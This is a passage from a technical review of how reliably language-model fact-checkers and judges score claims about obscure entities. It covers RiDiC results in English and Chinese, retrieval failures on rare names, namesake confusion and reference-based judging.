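| Disasters | Own page | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Disasters | With search results | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Disasters | With linked pages | – | – | 0.59 | – |
| Cars | Own page | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Cars | With search results | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Cars | With linked pages | – | – | 0.55 | – |

Adding search results removes more than two-fifths of the gap between famous and obscure entities for all three subjects. The gap also narrows for Llama and Qwen in every case, by 0.04 to 0.11. GPT-5's gap on rivers differs by 11 points between the two settings, so at least one of the two figures must be off from the true gap by 5.5 points or more.

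Some of the gap is real. Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata, which doesn't require a language model as checker. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though head rivers are generally longer. As a share of the river's length, the average error rose from head to tail from 10% to 17% for GPT-5, from 7% to 63% for Llama and from 3% to 80% for Qwen. Mistakes in Wikidata may account for part of the increase. But GPT-5 may also have avoided some errors by leaving lengths out, since the comparison covers 420 of its answers about tail rivers, against 496 of Llama's and 507 of Qwen's.

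### Why more evidence should not lower a score

Adding search results to a page doesn't remove any of the support the page provides, so with a perfect checker it could never lower the score. GPT-5's score on head rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66 when search results were added. At least 8 of every 100 claims must therefore have passed with the page alone and failed with the search results added. The checker was wrong at least once about each of these claims, because it either accepted a claim the page didn't support or later rejected one the page did support. By the same reasoning, it was wrong at least once about at least 12% of the claims about head disasters and 10% of those about head cars.

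False rejections with the larger pool seem more likely to explain most of these cases. The model only has to find one supporting paragraph, so an extra paragraph about something else should not make it reject a claim it would otherwise approve. Some search results may have exposed false claims that the checker had approved, but the experiment can't show how many. Braslavski and colleagues observe that the main pages of head and torso entities already appear to contain enough information, which would explain why search results didn't help, but not why they did harm.

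The three writers' scores suggest that search results changed many more verdicts than the net figures show. On head rivers, Llama's score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, Qwen's from 0.61 to 0.57 and GPT-5's from 0.74 to 0.66. All three drops fit if search results gave every approved claim about a 16% chance of being rejected and every rejected claim about a 15% chance of being approved, whoever wrote it. On that estimate, about 12 of every 100 claims by GPT-5 lost their approval and 4 gained it, so about 16 verdicts changed, twice the net fall of 8. The estimate is rough because the published scores are rounded, but it explains why the most accurate writer lost the most, since more of its claims were approved to begin with. GPT-5's lead over Llama also shrank on head disasters, from 0.16 to 0.06.

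A rise in the tail is harder to interpret. When GPT-5's score on tail rivers rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the search results may have supported true claims that a short page omits, or the checker may have accepted false claims because a paragraph about another river looked similar. GPT-5's tail scores for disasters and cars fell, and the score for tail cars was 8 points lower with linked pages than with the car's own page, so the checker made errors on obscure subjects too.

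Nobody labeled RiDiC's claims by hand, so none of the settings is known to be right. The nearest thing to a test of the English checker is Lage and Ostermann's work, in which a Llama 3.1 checker overrated the least accurate writer of biographies and underrated the most accurate. If the English checker does the same on rivers and cars, RiDiC's single-page scores are too low for head entities and too high for some tail entities, and the true gap between head and tail is wider than either setting shows.

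### Tropical Storm Edouard, claim by claim

Braslavski and colleagues print the verdicts on two sentences that GPT-5 wrote about storms. One says Edouard never reached hurricane strength but brought heavy rainfall, localized flooding and gusty winds to coastal Texas and Louisiana. The checker treated this sentence as four claims.

| Claim about Edouard | Own page | With search results | With linked pages |
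|---|---|---|---|
| It brought localized flooding | Rejected | Supported | Supported |
| It brought heavy rainfall | Rejected | Supported | Supported |
| It never attained hurricane strength | Rejected | Rejected | Supported |

The checker accepted the remaining claim, about gusty winds, in both settings, so the sentence scored 0.25 with the page alone and 0.75 with search results.

All four claims are true. Tropical Storm Edouard, which hit Texas and Louisiana in August 2008, peaked at 65 mph, below the 74 mph threshold for a hurricane, and its heavy rain caused minor inland flooding. The storm's own page gives the peak winds and describes the rain and flooding. Unless that page has grown since the team copied it, the evidence was available for the three rejections, and either the program picked the wrong five paragraphs or the model failed to draw the conclusion from the right ones. To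 check the claim about hurricane strength, the model must compare the winds with the threshold, a small inference, whereas a linked page may state the point outright. Search results could also have made that claim harder to check, because a different Edouard was a Category 4 hurricane in 1996.

The other sentence is about Hurricane Debby. With the page alone, the checker accepted that Debby brought heavy rain to Puerto Rico but rejected heavy rain in the Dominican Republic and flash flooding in the Lesser Antilles. With search results, it accepted both. In all three settings, it rejected the claim that Debby dissipated "without causing severe destruction". Human annotators might have disagreed about that claim too, because the same sentence mentions several deaths.

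Across the two storms, search results turned four rejections into approvals and reversed no approvals, which raised the score from two of eight claims to six. Both storms must belong to the tail, since only tail entities have linked pages, but they can't be typical of it. GPT-5's average score for tail disasters fell from 0.63 to 0.62 when the team added search results, so about as many claims elsewhere in the tail must have lost approval as gained it. The paper prints no example of a claim that lost approval.

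### Displaced and distracting paragraphs

The checker reads at most five paragraphs, which suggests one way a claim could lose its approval. If the page already fills all five places, a search result that repeats the river's name and a few words of the claim can displace the paragraph that settles whether the claim is true.

Displacement should do more damage on claims about famous subjects, because their pages tend to be longer. If a page has only two paragraphs, the decisive one ranks first or second, so at least four paragraphs from the search results must outrank it to push it out. On a long page, the decisive paragraph may rank fifth, and a single better match is enough. This fits the larger falls for famous subjects, but it is a conjecture until someone checks which paragraphs dropped out.

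The other possibility is distraction, in which the decisive paragraph is still present but the others mislead the model. Min and colleagues saw this in 5 of the 30 errors they reviewed. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) measured it on questions with known answers by keeping the relevant passage in the prompt and adding an irrelevant one. The study scored each irrelevant passage by how likely a model was to attempt an answer, instead of abstaining, when it saw only that passage. Adding a strongly distracting passage cut accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, and weakly distracting passages did much less harm. If checking a claim is about as sensitive to distraction as answering a question, distraction alone could produce falls as large as those for RiDiC's head entities.

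Five paragraphs may be too many for a single short claim. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) varied the number of pieces of evidence a checker received for each claim and found that one or two worked best on its set of complex claims. The checker lacked information when it had too few, and irrelevant text lowered its accuracy when it had too many.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how different kinds of damage to good evidence affect a checker's accuracy. The evidence came from professional fact-checking articles about 190 claims in each of four languages, after a language model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. One of the two checkers was Llama-3.1-8B, which RiDiC also uses. With intact evidence, it judged 80.0% of English claims correctly. Removing 40% of the text, starting with the sentences most similar to the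 claim, lowered this to 55.8%, and altering details in such sentences lowered it to 22.1%. Random irrelevant sentences did much less harm. In German, replacing 40% of the sentences with random ones lowered the checker's accuracy only from 70.5% to 66.8%, while deleting sentences at random without replacing them lowered it to 49.5%.

On this evidence, losing a relevant paragraph does more harm than gaining an irrelevant one, which favors displacement as the explanation for RiDiC's results. But a Wikipedia search doesn't return random paragraphs. A paragraph about a neighboring river that has a different length and source is more like Shah's altered sentences than her random ones. Her scoring also differs from RiDiC's. Nearly all of the English claims were false, and only the label "refuted" counted as correct, so "not enough evidence" was scored as an error. In a scheme with two labels, both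 answers reject the claim. The German figures are less certain than the English ones, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims only if all 190 are counted, and only 109 of those were labeled "refuted".

Two more runs on RiDiC would separate the explanations. The first would give the checker the original five paragraphs plus the five best from the search results. This would rule out displacement, so any remaining fall would be due to distraction or to corrected false acceptances. The second would work like the two-stage BAFE checker and recheck only the claims that had failed on the page, using only the search results. No claim accepted on the page could then be lost, so GPT-5 would score at least 0.74 on head rivers and at least 0.53 on tail rivers. A stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B might ignore distracting paragraphs, but it would still lack any that the search step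 left out.

The effect also appears outside RiDiC. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that the choice of evidence source changed scores more than any of the five training methods it compared did.

### The same experiment in Chinese

Changing the language also changes the evidence, because Wikipedia's coverage varies between languages. Braslavski and colleagues asked the same three models to write in Chinese about the 720 rivers, 723 disasters and 395 cars in the set that have Chinese Wikipedia pages. They used Qwen2.5-7B to check the answers against Chinese pages. The table gives GPT-5's scores.

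| Subject | Evidence | Head | Torso | Tail | Head minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Own page | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rivers | With search results | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Disasters | Own page | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Disasters | With search results | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Cars | Own page | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Cars | With search results | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

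In English, search results narrowed GPT-5's gap. In Chinese they widened it for every subject, and for disasters they made it five times as large. Someone who wanted to show that GPT-5 is nearly as reliable on obscure disasters as on famous ones could cite the Chinese single-page scores, and someone who wanted to show the opposite could cite the same answers with search results added. (The head contains only 20 disasters, so its average might change with a different selection, but the two settings score the same answers.)

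On tail disasters, the checker often broke the rule that more evidence should never lower a score. At least 24 of every 100 claims lost their approval when it was given more evidence, which is more than 60% of those that had passed. The checker was wrong about each of these claims in one setting or the other. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the ranking program handles Chinese paragraphs poorly and so puts misleading ones near the top. The results on tail rivers offer some support for this. A page that links to a river refers to that river and not a namesake, and GPT-5 scored 0.27 with linked pages but 0.15 with search results. On tail disasters, however, it scored 0.15 in both settings.

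The small gaps in the single-page setting have at least two possible explanations. GPT-5 may be more even across popularity levels in Chinese, as Braslavski and colleagues infer, or the checker may hardly be able to tell true claims from false ones. Such a checker would also produce small gaps, because its multiplier 1 − r − f is close to zero. If GPT-5's true gap on disasters in Chinese were 0.25, the same as its measured gap in English, a multiplier of 0.24 would reduce it to 0.06. The head score also suggests a weak checker. If the score were accurate, more than half of what GPT-5 writes in Chinese about the world's 20 best-known disasters would be false, which would be strange given that the English checker approved 88% of what it wrote about them in English.

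### Thin evidence or weak language skills

Chinese scores could be lower because Chinese pages contain less information, the checker is worse at Chinese, or the models write less accurately in Chinese. Braslavski and colleagues mention weaker writing and limited reference data as likely causes, and they add in their limitations section that current models perform worse in languages other than English.

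Thin pages can't easily explain all of the drop in GPT-5's scores from English to Chinese. In RiDiC's source data, editors had marked 73% of the Chinese pages on rivers as stubs, compared with 57% of the English ones. Only 6% of the Chinese pages on disasters and 5% of those on cars were stubs, below the English shares of 8% and 12%. If missing text were the main cause, scores should have fallen most for rivers, but GPT-5's overall scores fell by 17 points for rivers and by about 25 for disasters and cars. Stub labels are a crude measure, however, since editors in different languages may apply them differently and a page without one can still be short.

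To test the checker itself, the team translated FActScore claims and their supporting pages from English into Chinese, so the Chinese evidence was as complete as the English, apart from translation errors. The checker estimated average precision at 53.9%, whereas human annotators had found 61.7%. This 7.8-point underestimate is sizable but less than a third of the difference between GPT-5's English and Chinese scores for disasters and cars.

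The checker's apparent strictness in Chinese may not be due to the language, because the test had no English control. When Lage and Ostermann used a Qwen model to check the biographies in English, its scores averaged about 9 points below the human annotators' scores. The comparison is loose because they probably used a different version of Qwen. But a checker that is too strict in English could easily be too strict in Chinese by a similar amount, even if the change of language had no effect. Running Qwen2.5-7B on the untranslated claims would show whether it did.

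In a similar test, *Multi-FAct* (2024) translated the human-labeled biographies into other languages, then used GPT-3.5 to translate them back into English before checking. The estimates were not significantly worse than for the English originals, and their correlation with the human scores was about the same. Translating text into English before checking it therefore seems to avoid much of the harm, at least when the text was first written in English. Such text is probably easier to translate into English than text that a model composed in another language.

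*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) examined the parts of the checker separately. Braslavski and colleagues summarize this and related work as showing that scores become unreliable in less-resourced languages because models are worse at splitting text into claims and there is less material to check the claims against. Additional knowledge sources made the evaluations more reliable. In RiDiC's Chinese test, however, extra pages made evaluation less reliable, so the benefit must depend on how well the program selects from them.

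Shah gives the clearest evidence that language skill matters by itself. Each claim came with a full fact-checking article, so no language was short of evidence. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English provided a comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with undamaged evidence.

| Claims | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
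| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

Translation raised Llama's accuracy on Romanian claims by almost 33 points, although the facts of each case were the same. Qwen started higher and gained only 8 points. The effect of language thus depends heavily on the model, so a comparison that changes both the language and the checker, as RiDiC's does, can't separate their effects. The claims also differed between languages, so the English and German rows don't isolate the effect of language the way the translated pairs do.

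In languages with few speakers online, the search for evidence and the verdict can both fail. *AfrIFact* (2026), a set of fact-checking tasks in ten African languages and English, tested the two separately. Even the best search models did poorly at finding documents across languages, and language models were unreliable at verifying claims. Showing a model a few worked examples improved verification by up to 43%, and training it on the task added as much as 26%. Changing the checker can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without new documents.

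Only part of this applies to rare entities in English. A checker reads a two-paragraph page about a minor river as fluently as a long page about the Yangtze, so there is no equivalent of the losses from weak Greek or Romanian. The checker still has difficulty choosing among search results when the subject's own page contains little information. RiDiC's Chinese scores probably exaggerate that difficulty, since poor ranking of Chinese text adds to it. A cleaner experiment would shorten the English pages of famous rivers to the length of a typical page about a rare entity and check the same answers again. The change in false rejections from the original verdicts would show how much of the low score for rare entities a short page can produce.

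## Tests of finding the right page and telling namesakes apart

FActScore and RiDiC give their checkers the subject's own Wikipedia page, so the checkers' error rates don't include mistakes caused by failing to find the right page. A checker searching the open web may find nothing about an obscure subject, or it may find a page about someone else with the same name.

### How a search can miss a rare name

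Older search programs match words. The standard method, BM25, favors passages that contain the query's words and gives extra weight to words that few passages contain. An unusual surname is therefore a strong clue, even if nobody has searched for it before.

Many newer systems use dense retrieval. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. When a query arrives, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and the program returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

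similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d the passage's, and the result is 1 when they point the same way. This lets a search for "physician" find a passage about a doctor. But the encoder learned where to place text from its training examples, which contain little information about rare names. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the vector often captures the type of answer wanted, such as a location, but fails to separate entities whose vectors lie close together. A question about a minor footballer's birthplace may then retrieve passages about other footballers' birthplaces.

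Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, demonstrated the problem using EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The top 20 passages contained the answer for 49.7% of questions with the dense retriever DPR and 72.0% with BM25. On a popular set of questions like those DPR was trained on, DPR scored higher, at 80.1% to BM25's 64.4%. DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

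DPR's errors seemed to come mostly from its passage vectors. It scored 25.4% on birthplace questions, and 73.9% after training on birthplace questions about other people. Training only the passage encoder raised the score almost as much, to 72.8%, but training only the question encoder raised it to just 45.4%. Before this training, the vectors for passages about birthplaces were bunched together, so the right passage was hard to pick out even with a better question vector.

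Dense retrievers have improved since 2021, but mostly on well-known subjects. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer in tests from *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). PopQA is another set of questions about entities of varying popularity. "Rare" means an entity frequency of 10 to 100, and "frequent" means over 10,000.

| Retriever | PopQA, rare | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, frequent |
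|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 88.7 | 49.3 | 70.5 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 81.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 |

BM25 still leads the three off-the-shelf dense retrievers on rare entities in PopQA. On rare entities in EntityQuestions, it is about level with the best two of them, although according to the paper's text it leads on both datasets. NV-Embed scores 35 points lower on rare entities than on frequent ones in PopQA, and 23 points lower in EntityQuestions.

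RPDR, which is Contriever with extra training on questions about less popular entities, gained 22 points on PopQA's rare entities, so the weakness on rare entities isn't inherent in dense retrieval. However, both the training and the test questions came from templates, and claims from a generated biography are more varied. Sciavolino and colleagues found that such training transfers poorly. Training DPR on birthplace questions alone raised its score across EntityQuestions only from 49.7% to 56.2%, and lowered its score on the original questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

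A rough calculation shows how much retrieval failures could matter to a fact-checker. ChatGPT, as FActScore's checker, wrongly rejected about 7% of true claims when it had the subject's page. Suppose it had to find the evidence itself, succeeded as often as NV-Embed does on PopQA, and rejected every claim for which it found none. Its false rejection rate would be

r = 1 − (0.899 × 0.93) = 0.16 for frequent entities

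r = 1 − (0.550 × 0.93) = 0.49 for rare ones

Such a checker would reject half of all true claims about obscure subjects, even though it reads their pages as well as those of well-known subjects. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for checkers that use Google, which doesn't rely on a single dense retriever. Some checkers also accept plausible claims when they find no evidence, which turns some false rejections into correct verdicts and some correct rejections into false acceptances.

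Dense retrievers can also favor the evidence a language model would expect. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. All eight retrievers tended to rank a passage higher when its answer was more likely under the language model, even if the passage stated the wrong relation. For someone like Samuel Oboh, whose name led a checker to accept that he was Nigerian, this bias could lead a retriever to rank a passage that mentions Nigeria above the one that calls him Canadian. The retriever would then reinforce the checker's mistake, although the paper did not test fact-checkers.

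### Measuring blind spots before anyone searches

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for what they call blind spots, meaning entities that a retriever regularly misses even when they are relevant. They drew a large random sample of Wikidata entities with English Wikipedia pages and gave each a retrieval probability score:

1. Take the entities that Wikidata links directly to the target. For a church called St. Martin's, one might be Romanesque architecture.
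2. Use the first paragraph of each linked entity's Wikipedia page as a query.
3. For each query, mix the target with 799 random entities that Wikidata doesn't link to the query. The first paragraph of its page represents each candidate.
4. Rank the 800 candidates by cosine similarity and record a hit if the target is in the top 50.

The score is the share of queries that produce a hit. Random ranking would score about 0.06. Taghavi and colleagues report an average of about 0.11 for Contriever. In their appendix, however, a baseline that predicts a score of zero for every entity is off by 0.23 on average, which implies that Contriever's average score is 0.23. The same reasoning gives an average of 0.50 for ReasonIR, a retriever built for reasoning tasks.

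They then trained a small model to predict the score from the entity's vector alone, so that developers can find likely blind spots without running searches. Its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. It did less well at sorting entities into low, middle and high bands. For Contriever, it was right 79.5% of the time, but always answering "low" would have been right 75.3%.

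The remedy, called ARGUS, adds text to the collection before anyone searches it. It picks out the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. It then runs a keyword search for each flagged name over the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and takes the top two results. It either appends each result to a separate copy of the document or has a language model write one new version with a description of up to five words after the name. It adds these new versions to the index alongside the original.

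Appending the paragraphs raised nDCG by an average of 3.4 points for the first five results and 4.5 for the first ten, across eight retrievers and three test collections. nDCG runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The versions written by the language model raised it by about two points. The starting scores were low. On the BRIGHT collection, for example, appending paragraphs raised the retriever BGE-M3's score for the first five results from 10.2 to 12.5.

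It isn't clear how much the flagging contributes. With BGE-M3, the program flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT, so describing the same number of names chosen at random should work about equally well. Yet on three of BRIGHT's ten subjects, ARGUS gained 3.5 points, while describing random names gained only 1.1.

Taghavi and colleagues connect blind spots to the long tail of rare entities, but they don't compare popular and obscure ones. Their queries are also unlike a fact-checker's. A claim about a parish church usually names it, but a paragraph about Romanesque architecture usually doesn't, so a low score may reflect a weak connection between two topics rather than a badly placed name. The test collections emphasize reasoning, so the gains may not carry over to fact-checking.

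ARGUS also depends on finding the right Wikipedia entry for a name. It has nothing useful to add for a person without an entry, and it may attach a description of a namesake. To guard against such mix-ups, the language model is told not to describe the time in "it was half past nine" as the album *Half Past Nine*. The method that only appends paragraphs has no such check.

### When several entities share a name

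In RiDiC's source collection, rivers share names most often, with 3,293 non-unique names compared with 194 for disasters and 169 for cars. The river figure covers 8% of the rivers with an English Wikipedia page if it counts rivers, or at least 16% if it counts names, since each shared name belongs to two or more rivers. Braslavski and colleagues observe that shared names become more common among less popular entities, though they give no figures by tier. They warn that this matters most when a checker searches for its evidence. A generated answer may say only "the Colorado River", without specifying which of the eight on English Wikipedia it means.

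In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested whether systems could find the right page among namesakes. They collected names shared by several Wikipedia subjects, such as Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a musician. For each name, they called the most-viewed subject the head and the others the tail. They then wrote a true and a false claim for each fact, such as the true claim that Abe Lincoln played the trombone and the false claim that he played the piano. The claims contain enough information to identify the right subject.

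For claims about people, DPR ranked a namesake's page above the right one 1.2% of the time when the subject was the best-known person with that name (the head) and 10.0% of the time when it was someone else with the name (the tail). For things such as films, songs and companies, the figures were 6.2% and 32.2%. TF-IDF, a keyword method similar to BM25, did much worse on claims about people, ranking a namesake first for 19.5% of head claims and 67.5% of tail claims. Matching the name helps to find a rare subject, but it can't distinguish between subjects that share the name.

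Although DPR had low confusion rates, it ranked the right page first for only 23.9% of claims about head people and 13.3% about tail people. Seven human readers did a simpler version of the task, in which they received a question and three pages about namesakes. They chose the right page every time when the namesakes were people and 97.9% of the time when they were things.

Chen and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to label claims and measured its accuracy. They gave it the right page in one setting and a retriever's top 20 pages in the other. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%.

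| Subject of the claim | Right page supplied | Top 20 retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular person with the name | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| Less popular people with the name | 80.3 | 57.7 |
| Most popular thing with the name | 63.9 | 61.4 |
| Less popular things with the name | 69.5 | 60.4 |

The checker was six or seven points more accurate on the less popular subjects when it had the right page, but slightly less accurate on them when it had to rely on search. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a checker's accuracy by popularity, and it suggests that the difficulty with obscure subjects is finding the evidence rather than reading it.

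The result has limits. The models are old, and "less popular" means only that a more popular namesake exists, so some of these subjects may be well known. Chen and colleagues kept only facts that appear in the first 350 tokens of a page, so the test doesn't cover pages that omit the relevant fact. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the extra errors were false acceptances or false rejections.

### Claims that are true of someone else

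Failing to find a page tends to cause false rejections, while finding a namesake's page can cause either false rejections or false acceptances. A checker that retrieves only pages about President Lincoln will probably reject the true claim that Abe Lincoln the musician played the trombone. But if the model that wrote the claim mixed up the two people, the namesake's page will support the false claim.

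*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-2-13b-chat. The birth year, 1936, belongs to a swimmer of that name, and the year of death, 1970, belongs to a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100% even though it combines two people into one.

The paper assumes that FActScore searches all of Wikipedia, but the original program reads only one page. It would avoid this error as long as someone had chosen the right page. SAFE and VeriScore search the web for each claim separately, so they don't have that protection.

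To catch blended biographies, the paper proposes a modified score called D-FActScore:

1. Split the text into claims, as before.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group as a whole.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

The score is still the share of supported claims, but a biography can no longer have half its claims supported by the swimmer's page and the other half by the footballer's. If a text clearly describes two different people, the claims about each person are grouped and checked against that person's page, so a model isn't penalized for explaining that the name is ambiguous.

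The researchers collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave the models five retrieved passages per name, which often covered more than one of those people, and asked for a biography. Three annotators scored 100 biographies by each of three models under both rules, and an automated scorer rated the same texts.

| Writer | Ordinary score, human | D-FActScore, human | Ordinary score, automated | D-FActScore, automated |
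|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

People judge 5.2% of Llama's claims wrong under the ordinary rule and 21.6% under the stricter one. The ordinary rule therefore accepts about three-quarters of the claims that fail the stricter one (f = 0.76), even when people apply it. The fraction is similar for ChatGPT and about one-half for Tulu. Llama beats Tulu under the ordinary rule because it copies more from the passages, but loses under the stricter rule because it more often combines facts about different people.

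The automated D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators, and its scores for individual biographies correlate with theirs at 0.75. However, its scores are 4 to 8 points too high. The error rates it measures are about a third to a half lower than those the annotators found, so it misses many of the claims it was designed to catch.

These rates come from names chosen because they are ambiguous, and they would be much lower for a typical sample. They are also little evidence of how popularity affects the model's choice. When the passages covered several people and the model wrote about just one, it chose the most-viewed person only 45% to 55% of the time. A model writing from memory might favor the famous namesake more often, because it has read more about that person.

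The method would be harder to use on the open web. Wikipedia gives each Dick Hanley a separate page, but a search for a doctoral student might return a LinkedIn profile and several pages of academic papers. The checker would have to work out which of these belong to the same person before checking any claims.

### Whether a judge can match two records

A language model could be used to tell namesakes apart. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 on a related task, deciding whether records in two databases describe the same thing. In one example, both records were named "The Fast and the Furious" and listed the same director, but one described the 2001 film and the other the whole series. One of the models called them a match with a confidence of 8 out of 10. When shown another program's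 correct decision that they did not match, it rated that decision only 3 out of 10.

Judges did very well in some of the tests. On records produced by one of the matching programs, they almost always scored true matches higher than false ones, as long as they didn't see the program's own decision. But most of the false matches were random pairs of records, which would rarely share a name, so this result doesn't show that a judge can tell namesakes apart, such as eight rivers all called the Colorado River.

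Another experiment gave the judges correct matches with the names hidden. For medical terms, this lowered the score by more than two points out of ten in 61% to 69% of pairs for six of the nine combinations of judge and prompt, and in 18% to 48% of pairs for the other three. Scores for general-interest entities were stable. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute the difference to the rarity of these medical terms in the models' training data.

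The study didn't sort entities by popularity, and medical databases differ from general ones in other ways, including how they organize their records. But if the study's explanation is right, a judge would also depend heavily on names when comparing pages about obscure people, and so would be least reliable when those people share a name.

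## Experiments on judges with and without an answer key

Without an answer key, an LLM judge can only use what it learned in training, and it learned least about obscure subjects. A key should remove most of the need for this knowledge, because the judge then only has to compare the answer with the key. Several experiments have tested judges with and without a key, and one also recorded whether the judge could answer each question itself.

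### Grading questions the judge got wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions were math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots. The other 160 were new questions about business and finance, such as how a company should account for leased telephones. Three analysts graded each answer using a reference solution that people had written or corrected. The team dropped the answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, which left 1,036.

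Five of the models also acted as judges. They graded the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The judges had answered the same questions, so the team could separate the questions each judge got right from the ones it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and analysts.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human reference |
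|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it couldn't. Three of the other four judges showed the same drop, and the exception, Yi, graded poorly in both groups. A human reference raised GPT-4o's lower figure to 0.67, but GPT-4o's own answer, which was usually wrong, raised it only to 0.24. Over all questions, the small Qwen model with human references (0.63) did better than GPT-4o with its own answers (0.52).

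Part of the fall could arise because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and the questions GPT-4o gets wrong are probably hard for other models too. But the team also had judges choose between one right and one wrong answer to the same question, which fixes the mix, and GPT-4o's kappa without a reference still fell from 0.51 to 0.28. With a human reference, its kappa was 0.80 on the questions it had got wrong, so the answers to those questions weren't inherently hard to grade. However, the analysts had read the same reference solutions, which probably accounts for some of the judges' improvement.

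GPT-4o's kappa over all questions was 0.48, higher than in either group. This can happen because a judge can also raise its overall kappa by approving fewer claims on harder questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of a model's claims about famous people are true, but only 10% of its claims about obscure people are. A judge that randomly approves 90% of the claims about famous people and 10% of those about obscure people has a kappa of 0 within each group but 0.64 on an equal mix of the two. So a judge can have a fairly high overall kappa even if it can't tell true claims from false ones within either group.

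The reference also has to be correct. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, judges' kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant, so who wrote the reference seems to matter less than whether it is correct. In practice, 15 of the 40 machine-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent.

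### From finance questions to rare entities

None of these questions was about an obscure person or place. Applying the result to rare entities takes three steps:

1. Models answer fewer questions correctly when the subject is rare, as many studies have found.
2. A judge without a key grades poorly when it can't answer the question itself, as Krumdick and colleagues found for math, reasoning and finance.
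3. The same is true when the judge lacks a fact, and not only when it fails at a calculation.

The third step is the uncertain one. The effect might be stronger for facts than for calculations, because a judge can check a calculation line by line even if its own attempt was wrong, but it can't work out by reasoning where a minor footballer was born.

It might also be weaker, because a model may notice that a name is unfamiliar but often has no sign that a calculation is wrong. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* describes a test in which three leading models said which of two people or things they knew more about. In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and one the model knew, a model chose the fictional one only once. A judge with this ability could decline to grade answers about unfamiliar people, but if its instructions require a verdict, it has to accept or reject those answers despite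 its ignorance.

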